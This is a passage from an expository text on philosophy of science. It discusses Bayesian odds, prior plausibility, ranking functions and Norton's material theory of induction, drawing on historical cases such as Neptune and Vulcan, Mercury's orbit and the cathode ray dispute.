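If the reasoner learns instead that the housemate avoids dairy, the prior stays the same, because people who avoid dairy also get hungry at night. But their snacks would rarely leave butter on the table, so the likelihood falls from 0.5 to 0.005, and the odds fall to 100 to 1. Background knowledge can therefore change a ranking by changing either how credible a hypothesis was beforehand or what it would lead one to expect.

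The same arithmetic applies to the staged snack from the first section. Its likelihood is 1, only twice that of a real snack. If people have real snacks only a thousand times as often as they stage them, the odds still favour a real snack by 500 to 1.

The winner of such a comparison may still be improbable, like the best of a bad lot, but the odds do set an upper limit on the loser's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* points out that a hypothesis that loses by 10,000 to 1 has a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, whatever other hypotheses there may be.

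### Salmon on plausibility arguments

Scientists often argue about whether a hypothesis is plausible before they test it. Salmon proposed that these arguments are judgements of prior probability. He was responding to Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who had argued that scientists can't settle a choice between fundamental theories by proof. Some critics took Kuhn to be calling science irrational. According to the textbook account of the time, a theory gains support when its predictions come true, regardless of how plausible it was to begin with, so plausibility arguments seemed only to help scientists think up ideas. Bayes' rule makes them part of evaluating a theory, because it requires a prior probability and these arguments supply it.

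One of Salmon's examples is an old argument about gravity. A force that spreads out evenly from a particle covers a sphere whose surface area grows with the square of the distance. This made it plausible, before anyone had tested the law, that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. The argument assumes that space is three-dimensional and Euclidean, as all competent physicists then believed.

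Plausibility arguments can also count against a hypothesis. In *Worlds in Collision*, Immanuel Velikovsky explained the biblical story of the sun standing still by claiming that the earth had briefly stopped rotating. This contradicts the conservation of angular momentum, so physicists gave it almost no credence. Salmon also thought the source of a hypothesis could affect its plausibility. When he asked a psychologist friend about *Dianetics*, L. Ron Hubbard's book on the mind, the friend said he would have to read it before condemning it, but already expected to condemn it. Hubbard had no training in psychology.

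If theories from a certain kind of source have nearly always failed, that record is evidence against the next one, though it may seem unfair to judge a theory by its author. Salmon thought that scientists making such judgements were asking whether a hypothesis is of a kind that tends to succeed. He granted that the experience behind their answers is far too rich for them to spell out.

### The catch-all hypothesis

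Salmon recommended comparing theories instead of scoring one alone because a comparison doesn't require P(E | K), the term that cancelled. This is the probability of the evidence whether or not the theory is true. To calculate it, one has to multiply the prior of every possible hypothesis by its likelihood and add up the results. Those hypotheses include "none of the above", which the philosopher Abner Shimony called the *catch-all*.

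Nineteenth-century physicists could work out what to expect if light was a wave or a stream of particles, but not how probable sharp shadows would be under the catch-all hypothesis that light is neither. Some theories that nobody has thought of would make sharp shadows certain and others would rule them out, and nobody can say how much weight each deserves. Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, called the question of how probable the evidence is under the catch-all "utterly intractable", because answering it would require predicting the future course of science. The vagueness that makes the catch-all hard to rank as an explanation therefore also leaves Bayes' rule without a probability it needs.

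Dividing one theory's equation by the other's removes the missing number and the prior of the catch-all. Under the resulting rule, someone who prefers H₁ should switch to H₂ if the evidence favours H₂ by a larger factor than the priors favour H₁. Evidence that both theories entail therefore cannot reverse the preference.

The drawback is that the odds between two theories can be correct without showing that both are in trouble. In the 1830s David Brewster, a British expert on optics, still rejected the wave theory of light, partly because it required an invisible ether filling space, which he found implausible. He had also discovered that a gas can block light of one precise colour while letting through light of almost the same colour, and he couldn't see how waves in an ether would do that. But the particle theory he preferred couldn't explain it either. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight,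 the catch-all was looking very strong at this point. The dark lines that the blocked light leaves in a spectrum were connected with the structure of atoms, and they later helped to overthrow classical physics.

### Weinert's reply

Salmon knew that the likelihoods of the theories being compared can also be uncertain. If the earth travels round the sun, as Copernicus held, the stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. The best astronomers of the time looked for this shift and found none. Defenders of Copernicus could answer that the stars are too far away for anyone to see it. Adding that claim raises the likelihood to 1, but the hypothesis is now "the earth moves and the stars are immensely distant", so its prior has to include the plausibility of the added claim, which looked like an excuse to most people at the time.

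The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe proposed instead that the sun circles a stationary earth while the other planets circle the sun. This explained why the stars didn't seem to shift and fitted Galileo's later observations of the phases of Venus. Salmon judged it clearly the best theory available until Newton. Crupi (2023), in *The case of early Copernicanism*, reports that much research has converged on a similar verdict, that the early Copernicans were right for the wrong reasons.

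The philosopher Friedel Weinert used some of the same history against Salmon. He studied the arguments for Copernicus's and Darwin's theories and, more briefly, Rutherford's discovery of the atomic nucleus, and concluded that plausibility arguments also have a role, arguably a more important one, in judging likelihoods. For example, experimenters in Rutherford's laboratory found in 1909 that a few of the alpha particles they fired at thin metal foil bounced back. This should almost never happen if an atom's positive charge is spread throughout its volume, but it should happen occasionally if the charge is concentrated in a tiny nucleus. Physicists could work this out from what they already knew about electrical repulsion, so their background knowledge favoured the nucleus whatever they had thought of the two models beforehand.

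In *The Appraisal of Theories*, Salmon sorted Kuhn's five marks of a good theory by where they enter Bayes' rule. Simplicity and consistency with accepted theories affect the prior, while accuracy, scope and fruitfulness can all enter through the likelihoods. But he used the word "plausibility" only for the prior, and Weinert's examples suggest that this usage is too narrow.

Part of the disagreement is about whether avoiding dairy makes the hypothesis implausible or makes the evidence unexpected, which depends on how much detail one puts into the hypothesis. In the kitchen example, the hypothesis that the dairy-avoiding housemate had a snack has a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.005. Suppose the likelihood is so low because only one in a hundred of this person's snacks involves butter. Then the more detailed hypothesis that the housemate had a snack *with butter* has a prior of 0.001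 and a likelihood of 0.5. Prior times likelihood is 0.0005 either way, so the odds against the burglar are still 100 to 1. Salmon makes the same move when he adds the distance of the stars to Copernicus's theory.

Darwin's argument is harder to classify. In *Reconsidering the Structure of Darwin's Long Argument*, Ioannidis (2025) argues that Darwin's evidence can satisfactorily support common descent only once the reader regards natural selection as possible in principle. This could be a point about the prior, since common descent may have been too implausible for the evidence to help until there was a conceivable mechanism. It could also be a point about likelihood, since without a mechanism nobody could tell what evidence common descent should produce. Both interpretations seem reasonable, and a reader in 1859 may well have had both doubts.

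### Ranking without numbers

Nobody knows that the prior probability of a midnight snack is 0.1, but we often don't need an exact figure. The formula uses only the *ratio* of the priors, and a rough range for that ratio may be enough. On an ordinary morning, the ranking will be the same whether the prior odds favour a snack over a hungry burglar by a thousand to one or a million to one.

In *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning*, the computer scientists Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern rank hypotheses without numbers. They treat a hypothesis as the set of possible situations in which it would be true. A probability measure gives each set a number from 0 to 1, while a *plausibility measure* gives it a value on any ordered scale with a top and a bottom, even one where some values can't be compared. The only other requirement is that a set must be at least as plausible as any set it contains,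 so the hypothesis that a burglar broke in and stopped to eat can't be more plausible than the hypothesis that a burglar broke in.

Suppose two people share the house. Both think a snack is more probable than either a burglar or a staged snack. But one thinks a burglar is more probable than staging, and the other thinks the reverse. If we rank one hypothesis above another only when both people do, the snack ranks first and the other two have no order between them. Halpern shows in *Conditional Plausibility Measures and Bayesian Networks* that any set of probability measures gives a plausibility measure in this way. This kind of ranking suits someone who is sure about some comparisons and has no idea about others.

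Evidence can change such a ranking too. In the measures that Halpern calls coherent, learning E makes H₁ more plausible than H₂ exactly when "H₁ and E" was already more plausible than "H₂ and E". So one compares a snack that left crumbs and butter with a burglar who left them. The odds formula makes the same comparison, since a prior times a likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis and the evidence are both true. But without numbers, one can't always combine the prior and the likelihood. If the snack was more plausible beforehand and the scene fits the burglar better, one still has to judge which consideration is stronger.

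### Ranking functions

The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed a system that can weigh such considerations against each other using small whole numbers. Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, in *Ranking Theory*, explain that a *ranking function*, written κ, measures how firmly someone disbelieves a proposition. Rank 0 means that the person doesn't disbelieve it at all, and higher ranks mean firmer disbelief, up to infinity for a contradiction. "A or B" gets whichever of the two ranks is lower. The rank of "A and B" is the rank of A plus the rank of B given A. With K left tacit, this leads to a formula much like the one for odds:

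κ(H₁ | E) − κ(H₂ | E) = [κ(H₁) − κ(H₂)] + [κ(E | H₁) − κ(E | H₂)].

The rank of the evidence cancels, as its probability did before, and we add ranks where we multiplied probabilities. Halpern mentions a standard reading on which each extra rank makes a proposition less probable by some fixed factor, which we can take to be ten for the kitchen example. The snack then has rank 1 and the burglar rank 5, and the scene has rank 0 given either. The burglar's rank is four higher, which matches odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of the snack. If the housemates are abroad, the snack has rank 6 and the burglar leads by one. If the housemate avoids dairy, the scene has rank 2 given a snack. The snack still leads by two, with a total of 3 against the burglar's 5.

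Ranks differ from rounded probabilities in how they combine. A hundred separate possibilities with a probability of 0.00001 each have a combined probability of 0.001, but if each has rank 5, the claim that one of them is true still has rank 5.

The two systems also treat outright belief differently. In ranking theory, a person believes a proposition if they disbelieve its denial to some degree, and a person who believes two propositions also believes that both are true. The second rule fails in probability theory if believing something only means thinking it more likely than not. In an example from Friedman and Halpern, two propositions each have a probability of 0.6, but the probability that both are true is 0.2. This matters for inference to the best explanation, which ends with someone accepting a hypothesis. Kern-Isberner and colleagues regard the relation between probability and belief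 as unsettled, so they develop ranking theory independently of probability.

Their own example is about a creature called Tweety. Someone thinks that if Tweety is a bird, it can fly. This person gives rank 1 to Tweety's being a penguin that can't fly and rank 4 to its being a penguin that can. If they then become certain that Tweety is a penguin, they subtract the rank of its being a penguin, which is 1, from both. A flightless Tweety now has rank 0 and a flying one rank 3, so they believe that Tweety can't fly. This conclusion follows from the opinions about penguins that they already held.

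### Where the priors come from

Probability theory requires a person's priors to be consistent with each other. If the probability of a burglar is 0.00001, the probability of no burglar must be 0.99999. But the theory allows someone to start with 0.1 for the burglar and 0.00001 for the snack. Ranking theory is similarly permissive. Kern-Isberner and colleagues describe a way to measure people's ranks from how they give up beliefs one after another, but this doesn't show whether their starting ranks were sensible.

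Enough evidence can make the prior odds unimportant. Salmon imagines a coin that lands heads 63 times in 100 tosses. Suppose we initially think the coin is ten times as likely to be fair as to be biased towards landing heads 60 per cent of the time. The result is about 25 times as probable if the coin is biased, so the odds now favour bias by about 2.5 to 1. If the same proportion continues for 500 tosses, the likelihood ratio reaches about ten million to one, enough to outweigh almost anyone's prior. Statisticians call this the "washing out" of the priors. It depends on people agreeing about the likelihoods, and on the evidence continuing to favour one side. In the kitchen example there is only one scene, and it is equally probable on both hypotheses, so the odds depend entirely on the priors.

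Philosophers have proposed three main sources for priors. Rudolf Carnap tried to derive them from the logical structure of a language, which Salmon thought hopeless for real scientific theories. Hans Reichenbach wanted to base them on how often similar theories had succeeded. L. J. Savage treated them as personal degrees of belief that only had to be coherent. Salmon objected that a scientist could then give a theory a low prior because of a hangover or a quarrel with a lover.

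Salmon's compromise was to let priors be personal as long as people try to base them on all their relevant experience and keep out their moods and prejudices. Such priors are rough estimates of how often hypotheses of a given kind succeed. Shimony thought experience also supports some general advice about setting priors. Serious scientists sometimes succeed, so their hypotheses should not get a prior of zero. But science is hard, so each hypothesis should start fairly low and the catch-all, which says that none of the proposed hypotheses is true, fairly high.

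This is sensible advice, but it requires choosing which kind a hypothesis belongs to. Velikovsky's theory belongs with theories by outsiders that contradict established physics, and nearly all of those fail. But Brewster could have grouped the wave theory either with theories that had just made a string of successful predictions or with theories that depend on an undetectable substance. Its prior would be quite different in the two cases, and counting past successes doesn't show which group is right.

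Sterpetti and Bertolaso (2018) conclude, more radically, that an account of discovery needs a notion of plausibility that isn't just probability. They argue that nobody can assign a hypothesis an objective probability, because scientists can't survey all the possible alternatives to it. This is a good reason to distrust a precise probability for a single theory. It has less force against a comparison of two theories, because the odds between them don't depend on the alternatives that nobody has thought of.

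Other philosophers accept the probabilities but want to add to them. Some explanationists would give the best explanation more probability than Bayes' rule allows, while John Norton traces the strength of such inferences to particular background facts. People who start with different beliefs can still reasonably rank the same explanations differently. Salmon showed an introductory class that a brightly lit ball bearing casts a shadow with a bright spot at its centre, as the wave theory of light predicts. One student examined the ball carefully, suspecting that it had a hole through it. That was a reasonable hypothesis for someone who had seen thousands of shadows, none of them with a bright spot in the middle.

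## How background knowledge decides which explanation wins

The French astronomer Urbain Leverrier twice explained a planet's odd motion by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Observers found the first of these unseen planets, but the second did not exist. Leverrier reasoned in the same way both times, so the form of his argument can't explain why only one of the inferences succeeded. Some philosophers conclude that we rank explanations using only our beliefs about the particular subject.

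### Neptune and Vulcan

The first case was the irregular orbit of Uranus. Leverrier began studying it in the summer of 1845, two years after John Couch Adams, as Physics Today's *The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery* recounts. Leverrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 an astronomer in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place. Others had seen Neptune before, but none had recognised it as a planet.

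The second case was Mercury, whose orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, mostly because the other planets pull on it. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017), a history of Leverrier's work, describes how he found that the known planets didn't account for all of the turning. His predictions differed from older observations by more than he could attribute to errors by astronomers as experienced as Lalande and Cassini. Adding 38 arcseconds a century to the turning, about a hundredth of a degree, made his predictions fit the observations almost perfectly. In September 1859 he suggested that a planet inside Mercury's orbit could be the cause. That December an amateur astronomer named Lescarbault wrote to say that he might have seen a planet crossing the sun. Leverrier examined Lescarbault's instruments in detail and took the report seriously. He named the planet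 Vulcan and kept looking for it, but never found it.

In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, accounts for the extra turning without another planet.

Both of Leverrier's inferences have roughly this form:

1. A planet departs from the path that Newton's theory predicts from the known bodies.
2. An unseen planet with the right mass and orbit would cause that departure.
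3. Newton's theory has succeeded too often for its failure to be a good explanation.
4. So there is probably an unseen planet.

If anything, the argument for an unseen planet looked stronger in 1859 than in 1846, because it had already worked once. Nautilus' *The Lessons of a Ghost Planet* describes a case for Vulcan that seemed too strong for observation to overturn. But while Newton's theory is accurate enough at the distance of Uranus that a leftover irregularity there does point to an unseen body, it is slightly wrong close to the sun, and Leverrier had no way of knowing that in 1859.

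Astronomers' beliefs about Vulcan changed before Einstein. A distant, faint planet beyond Uranus could easily escape notice, but a planet near the sun, though hard to see in the glare, should sometimes have shown up as a dark spot crossing the sun's face. By 1895 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb thought that a planet heavy enough to disturb Mercury could not have gone undiscovered for so long. The argument for Vulcan had the same premises as before, but its conclusion had become much less plausible.

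Astronomers still face this kind of choice with galaxies, which rotate too fast for the matter anyone can see in them. Most astronomers suppose that galaxies contain unseen "dark" matter instead of changing the theory of gravity. Science News' *Trust in gravity isn't always the best astronomy policy* points out that it is never clear in such cases whether scientists should revise the main theory or an assumption they have combined with it. The discovery of Neptune is a precedent for supposing that there is unseen matter, while Mercury's orbit is a precedent for changing the theory of gravity.

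### Norton's material theory of induction

The philosopher John Norton thinks that all inductive inference, in a broad sense that includes abduction, depends on particular facts in this way. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2021) argues that an inductive inference is good because of a background fact about its subject. He rejects the usual view that an inference is good if it fits an approved pattern, because he thinks no such pattern is universal.

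Norton's main example is about crystals. Marie Curie examined a tiny sample of radium chloride, saw that its crystals were like those of barium chloride, and inferred that the same was true of radium chloride in general. Her inference seems to follow the pattern "some Fs are G, so all Fs are G", but that pattern would also support inferring that all radium chloride is in Paris, because the sample was there. In *Author's responses* (2021), a set of replies to critics, Norton says that the inference about crystals is good because each crystalline substance generally has a single characteristic form. No similar fact connects a substance with a city. Some substances do crystallise in more than one way, so Curie risked being wrong.

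Norton studied well-known scientific examples of abduction, including Darwin on the origin of species, Lavoisier on combustion and Einstein on Mercury's orbit. He had hoped to find a feature of good explanations that makes them likely to be true. Instead, he found that scientists usually showed what was wrong with the competing explanations, and that the examples share only a loose two-step pattern.

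The first step is to compare how well the hypotheses fit the evidence. The favoured hypothesis fits it, usually by entailing it. A rival may *contradict* the evidence, either directly or when combined with background facts, or it may have an *evidential debt*, meaning that it needs a further assumption for which nobody has evidence. The existence of Vulcan was an assumption of this kind, and so was the existence of Neptune until the astronomer in Berlin found it.

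The second step goes from "better than its rivals" to "best", and from there to acceptance. It requires a reason to think that no other hypothesis would do as well. Sometimes background facts provide one by showing that the list of hypotheses is complete. More often, scientists trust that they have thought of every serious possibility. Norton considers this the fragile part of the inference, and van Fraassen and Stanford pointed out the same weakness.

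Norton also complains that philosophers rely too much on examples about human behaviour. Someone who sees snowshoe tracks infers that a person on snowshoes has passed, and the only rival explanations are fanciful, such as Lipton's trained monkey on snowshoes. The same complaint applies to the staged midnight snack. In science, rival explanations are often serious, and ruling them out can take decades.

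### Mercury in two steps

Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit shows how the first step works. A few months before Einstein announced it, his colleague Erwin Freundlich published a survey of the existing proposals, and Norton goes through the four it considered.

| Proposal | What it assumed | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen planets | One or more planets between the sun and Venus | Newcomb could find no arrangement that fitted the known irregularities. |
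| A flattened sun | A sun flattened enough to disturb Mercury | Observations of the sun ruled out so much flattening. |
| A change to Newton's law (Asaph Hall) | Gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.0000001574 instead of 2 | The change would disturb the moon's motion in a way that observers didn't see. |
| Matter around the sun (Hugo von Seeliger) | Enough matter in the zodiacal light, a faint halo around the sun | Freundlich calculated that the halo held far too little matter. |

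Each proposal could produce the extra turning of Mercury's orbit, or seemed able to. Astronomers rejected them because of other things they knew, some of which had little to do with Mercury. Hall's law failed because of the moon. (The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that, in principle, any belief can turn out to be relevant to any other.)

General relativity gave the right amount of turning for Mercury's orbit, and Einstein stressed that he hadn't needed any special hypothesis. The physicists Max Born and Wolfgang Pauli both remarked that he had added no arbitrary constants. Norton treats an assumption that needs independent evidence as a debt. An unseen planet is a debt of this kind, and so is an adjustable number such as the small addition to the exponent in Hall's law. Einstein's explanation had no such debts.

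Nobody took the second step. Einstein called the result "an important confirmation" of his theory, which is much weaker than saying it showed the theory to be true. Freundlich's survey had ruled out the existing proposals but not those nobody had thought of.

Norton then imagines that nineteenth-century astronomers had found Vulcan exactly where Leverrier expected it. That would have supplied the missing evidence for the planet and given Newton's theory a second success after Neptune. General relativity would have been in serious trouble, because it would still have predicted that Mercury's orbit turns by an extra 43 arcseconds a century, when Vulcan's pull already accounted for that motion. Since the theory would have been just as elegant, Norton concludes that its elegance contributed almost nothing to the support it gained from Mercury.

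The thought experiment shows only that elegance can't save a theory from contrary evidence, which few defenders of inference to the best explanation would deny. Elegance could still count when two theories both fit the evidence. Norton says in the same chapter that the strongest support for general relativity comes from our aesthetic appreciation of it. Perhaps he means support for the theory as a whole and not the support it gets from Mercury's orbit, but the remark still sits awkwardly with his view that elegance is overrated.

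He is more convincing about assumptions that lack evidence. Astronomers objected to Vulcan because they had no evidence for it, not because adding a planet made Newton's explanation less simple. If someone had seen Vulcan, the explanation would have contained just as many planets, and nobody would have held that against it.

### Does explanation do any work?

Norton calls his account "inference to the best explanation without explanation". In the first step, we reject rivals because they contradict what we know or need unsupported assumptions, and we can recognize these faults without a theory of what an explanation is. He quotes an earlier version of this view, in which the philosophers Timothy Day and Harold Kincaid wrote of inferences to the best explanation, "It is the substantive assumptions that do the real work."

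Norton argues the same about Lipton's main example, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis. In his hospital, many more women died of childbed fever in one maternity clinic than in another. Several measures against other suspected causes made no difference. Semmelweis then had the doctors, who also handled corpses, wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths in the first clinic fell below those in the second. Lipton describes this as choosing the best explanation. Norton says Semmelweis just found the one change that made a difference, and that Semmelweis's own account of his reasoning makes no essential use of explanation.

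A defender of Lipton could answer that finding what made the difference *is* finding the explanation. Norton partly concedes this when he says that explanation plays no role unless fitting the evidence without contradiction or evidential debt counts as a thin form of explaining. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as an explanation.

Davey (2020), in *Inference to the Best Explanation and Norton's Material Theory of Induction*, separates two claims that Norton treats as one. Davey accepts that facts about the subject license inductive inferences, but thinks Norton hasn't shown that there are no universal rules of induction, because he finds Norton's argument against reducing all induction to inference to the best explanation unpersuasive. On Davey's view, inference to the best explanation could be a universal rule, while the facts determine which conclusion it supports in each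 case.

Davey also asks what could justify the step from "better" to "best". Norton replies that he doesn't think it is justified. He was describing what scientists do, and he regards the step as a common weakness of the examples. He adds that nobody has stated a universal rule precisely enough to use, and that one of the works Davey cites in defence of such a rule calls inference to the best explanation a slogan that people can develop in different ways.

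The disagreement matters less in practice than it may seem to. Even if Davey is right and one rule covers both Uranus and Mercury, an astronomer in 1859 who knew the rule would still have needed to know how accurate Newton's theory is near the sun.

*Explanatory reasoning in the material theory of induction*, a mostly sympathetic paper, raises a more damaging problem. The winning theory often rests on assumptions that haven't been established either. Darwin needed the earth to be extremely old, which some physicists doubted, and he needed intermediate forms that nobody had found. If such assumptions are enough to reject a rival theory, it seems arbitrary to excuse Darwin's. The paper's answer is that we have to judge how likely each assumption is to be confirmed. Biblical literalists could fit much of Darwin's evidence by supposing that species had evolved extraordinarily fast since Noah's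 Ark, in places such as the Galapagos Islands. Darwin could reasonably expect that nobody would ever establish this. His own assumptions seemed more likely to be confirmed, and later work on radioactivity and heredity did confirm some of the important ones.

This amendment seems right, but it changes the theory. Once the background facts are settled, checking for a contradiction takes only logic, but judging whether someone will find evidence for an assumption requires a sense of how the world works. So in Norton's first step, the world model both provides the facts that rule out some rivals and determines how seriously to take the debts of the rest.

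The same paper defends Norton against an old objection that fitting the evidence isn't enough to explain it. Given the angle of the light, we can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. The paper replies that in this example one fact is supposed to explain another, whereas Norton is concerned with theories. That reply is fair for Einstein's and Darwin's theories, but it helps less with the kitchen example, where a snack explains some crumbs and both are particular facts.

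In *A Material Theory of Abduction*, Aizawa (2026) accepts Norton's emphasis on local facts but still thinks that explaining something can confirm a hypothesis. His example is an experiment that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 on the giant nerve fibre of a squid. They changed the voltage across the fibre's membrane by 65 millivolts and measured the current. In ordinary sea water, which contains sodium, the current at first flowed inwards. This early inward current disappeared in a solution without sodium and largely returned when they put the fibre back in sea water. They explained the inward current as sodium ions entering the fibre.

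Aizawa notes that Hodgkin and Huxley didn't list rival hypotheses and reject them. On his account, the current exists because the ions move, so if the ions explain the current, ions must have moved in. This is true, but it assumes that the ions do explain the current. Before we know that, we know only that they *would* explain it, and so would other things, such as damage the sodium-free solution might have done to the fibre. Aizawa himself says that the return to ordinary sea water counts against this possibility, an argument that looks a lot like Norton's first step.

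### What supports the background beliefs?

If background beliefs decide which explanation wins, we need some reason to trust them. Many of them came from earlier inferences to the best explanation. Leverrier, for example, relied on Newton's theory, which people had accepted partly because it explained so much.

Norton answers that each background fact is supported by other inductive inferences, which depend on further facts. Curie could rely on general facts about crystals because more than a century of earlier work supported them. Norton denies that this leads to an endless regress, because the facts don't form a hierarchy in which each level needs a deeper one. This realistically describes how scientists support their claims, but beliefs can support one another and still all be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, had many connected reasons to believe in the ether.

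The philosopher Richard Boyd gave a more ambitious defence of abduction in the 1980s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientific methods depend heavily on accepted theories. To protect an experiment from disturbances, for example, scientists have to know what could disturb it.
2. These methods are reliable, since they keep producing theories that predict well.
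3. The best explanation of their reliability is that the theories behind them are at least approximately true.
4. Scientists reached those theories mostly by abduction.
5. So abduction is reliable.

Larry Laudan and Arthur Fine objected that this argument is circular. Its third step is itself an inference to the best explanation, and the argument was supposed to settle whether such inferences are reliable.

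Stathis Psillos replied by distinguishing two kinds of circle. An argument is *premise-circular* if its conclusion is one of its premises, as in "abduction is reliable, so abduction is reliable". It is *rule-circular* if it uses a rule of inference to reach a conclusion about that same rule. Psillos grants that premise-circular arguments are always worthless. But he thinks a rule-circular argument can be acceptable as long as using the rule doesn't guarantee a favourable verdict on it. Boyd's argument passes this test, because someone who used abduction might have found that the best explanation of scientific success was something other than true theories. (Peirce's defence of the guessing instinct was circular in a similar way.)

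The encyclopedia tests this reply with a parody in which scientists always infer the *worst* explanation of their evidence, and their theories nearly always fail. One of them argues that the rule's reliability would be the worst possible explanation of the failures it produced, so by that rule they should conclude that it is reliable. This argument is absurd, but it is rule-circular in the same way as Boyd's.

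Psillos excludes the parody by adding a condition that there must be no reason to distrust the rule. The imaginary scientists have plenty of reason to distrust theirs, since their theories keep failing. But abduction has also led people to accept falsehoods, and nobody has said how many falsehoods should make us distrust it. Psillos adds that the argument needn't persuade people who reject abduction, but can reassure those who already use it. That is a much more modest aim than Boyd's argument seems to have.

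Other philosophers avoid the circle by counting successes. Each successful abduction, such as the one about Neptune, adds some support to the claim that abduction is reliable, just as each new black raven supports the claim that all ravens are black. This argument doesn't use abduction, so it might convince a sceptic. But a fair count would have to include failures such as Vulcan, as well as failures that nobody has discovered yet, which are harder to count.

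If inferences to the best explanation were right four times out of five, that success rate would give Leverrier some confidence in both of the planets he proposed, Neptune and Vulcan, but no reason to think Neptune was more likely to exist. To judge that, he needed beliefs about gravity near the sun, which a general argument for abduction can't supply.

### Same evidence, different rankings

If background beliefs determine how explanations rank, two people can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence without either making a mistake in logic. Norton thinks this happened with many of Darwin's critics. Upland geese have webbed feet but rarely go near water. Darwin took such facts as evidence against the separate creation of each species, because he assumed that a creator would give animals only useful features. A critic who didn't presume to know a creator's purposes had no reason to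 find the geese surprising.

A clearer case is the dispute over cathode rays, which Norton calls a duel of abduction because both sides used the same kind of argument. In 1894 the German physicist Philipp Lenard sent cathode rays into a near vacuum, which physicists at the time believed contained only the ether and traces of matter. Light can cross a vacuum, but sound can't because it needs matter to carry it. The cathode rays got through, so Lenard concluded that they were a process in the ether, like light.

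Lenard knew that magnets bend cathode rays as they would a stream of charged particles, which was later an important part of J. J. Thomson's case that the rays were particles. But Lenard thought the resemblance was superficial. He had found that the amount of bending stayed the same whatever gas the rays passed through, which he didn't expect of moving matter. Heinrich Hertz had also tested whether the rays would move a delicately balanced magnet, as a stream of charge should, and had seen no effect.

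Thomson couldn't see how a uniform magnetic field would bend a wave. A wave bends when one part of it travels faster than another, as light does in the hot air that produces a mirage, but a uniform field is the same everywhere. The rays curved in such a field all the same, so he concluded that they weren't waves, and his experiments of 1897 fitted charged particles very well. In terms of the odds formula, the two men disagreed about the likelihoods, since Thomson, unlike Lenard, thought the bending would be very improbable if the rays were waves.

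Each ranking was reasonable given what its author believed, but Norton's theory complicates this claim. He describes Thomson's inference as being as good as any, although it relied on a false assumption about waves. In his replies to critics, however, he says that an inference is a fallacy if the background claim meant to support it is false. By that standard, both Thomson's inference and Leverrier's inference to Vulcan were fallacies. Whether the facts support a conclusion is a different question from whether a person has reasoned well from what they believe. Norton says that his theory is only about relations between propositions, so it addresses the first question.

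People can also disagree while accepting the same facts. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) objects to Norton that the main disputes about induction are over its proper aims and standards. Two physicists in 1915 could have agreed about everything in Freundlich's survey and still disagreed about whether Einstein's success with Mercury was enough reason to accept his theory. The objection applies mostly to Norton's second step, which requires deciding how much evidence is enough. It applies less to the cathode ray dispute, where both men made factual assumptions that experiments could test.

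The experiments brought Lenard and Thomson closer together. In his Nobel lecture of 1906, Lenard accepted Thomson's results as decisive but still called cathode rays electricity without matter. Thomson thought they were matter in a very finely divided state. In 1927 Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer found that electrons scatter from a nickel crystal in the patterns that waves make. Quantum theory gives electrons properties of both particles and waves, and it allows a uniform magnetic field to bend an electron wave into a circle without changing its speed.

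## What makes one explanation better than another

Defenders of inference to the best explanation usually rank explanations by merits such as simplicity and scope, and treat the ranking as a guide to truth. Norton, by contrast, thinks elegance and similar merits do little to support a theory.

### The explanatory virtues

Cabrera compares several lists of explanatory virtues, including Thomas Kuhn's and Peter Lipton's, and finds that they share many virtues under different names. These five are among the most common.

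| Virtue | An explanation has more of it if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | it supposes fewer new things, or fewer kinds of thing | The remote control has one faulty part, not two. |
| Scope | it explains more facts | Natural selection explains fossils as well as useless organs. |
| Unification | it connects facts that seemed unrelated | Newton's gravity covers both falling stones and orbiting planets. |
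| Mechanism | it describes how the cause produces the effect | A process inside the cells of sunflowers turns them towards the sun. |
| Fit with accepted theory | it contradicts less of what people already have reason to believe | An unseen planet disturbs Uranus, so Newton's law can stand. |

Dellsén separates two meanings of "simplicity". Parsimony is how few things exist according to a theory, and elegance is how neatly the theory can be stated. An elegant theory is easier to work with, but he doubts that elegance makes it more likely to be true. He has the same doubt about testability, which some lists include. A testable theory is easier to check, but it may well be false.

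Scope has a better claim to be a sign of truth. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally probable and make a fact E₁ equally probable, but only H₂ explains a further fact E₂. The posterior odds of H₂ to H₁ are then

P(E₂ | H₂, E₁) / P(E₂ | H₁, E₁).

Once a fact E₁ is known, a second fact E₂ favours hypothesis H₂ over H₁ if H₂ makes E₂ more probable than H₁ does. E₂ shifts the odds most when it is a different kind of fact from E₁. Darwin could explain both why species differ on either side of an ocean and why a human hand has bones like those in a bat's wing. Someone who thought that God had made separate species for each region could explain the regional differences but not the bones, and the regional differences would give them no reason to expect the bones. More regional differences would hardly have changed the odds, because the earlier ones would have led both sides to expect them.

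Van Fraassen answers that probability theory doesn't require anyone to find the bones surprising. He is right, but a critic of Darwin who didn't find them surprising would still have to explain why separately created animals should share a skeleton.

Parsimony is harder to defend. If two theories are identical except that one adds an extra object, the theory without the object is at least as probable. But real rivals are seldom related in this way. For example, Ptolemy's astronomy needed epicycles (small circles added to the planets' paths) and Kepler's didn't, but the two theories also disagree about whether the planets go round the Earth or the Sun. The philosopher Richard Swinburne considers it a basic principle of reason that simpler theories are more likely to be true. Van Fraassen objects that this amounts to assuming that the world contains few things, which nobody could know without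 looking.

Scientists don't always prefer parsimony either. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, called it "a very dangerous implement in biology". The physicist Paul Dirac argued that since quantum mechanics allows magnets with a single pole, it would be surprising if none existed. Dellsén concludes that how much simplicity we should expect depends on the subject and on what we already believe about it. Electronic devices usually stop working because one part has failed, so a single fault is a good guess when one breaks. A historian explaining a war has no similar record of wars with single causes to rely on.

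### When the virtues conflict

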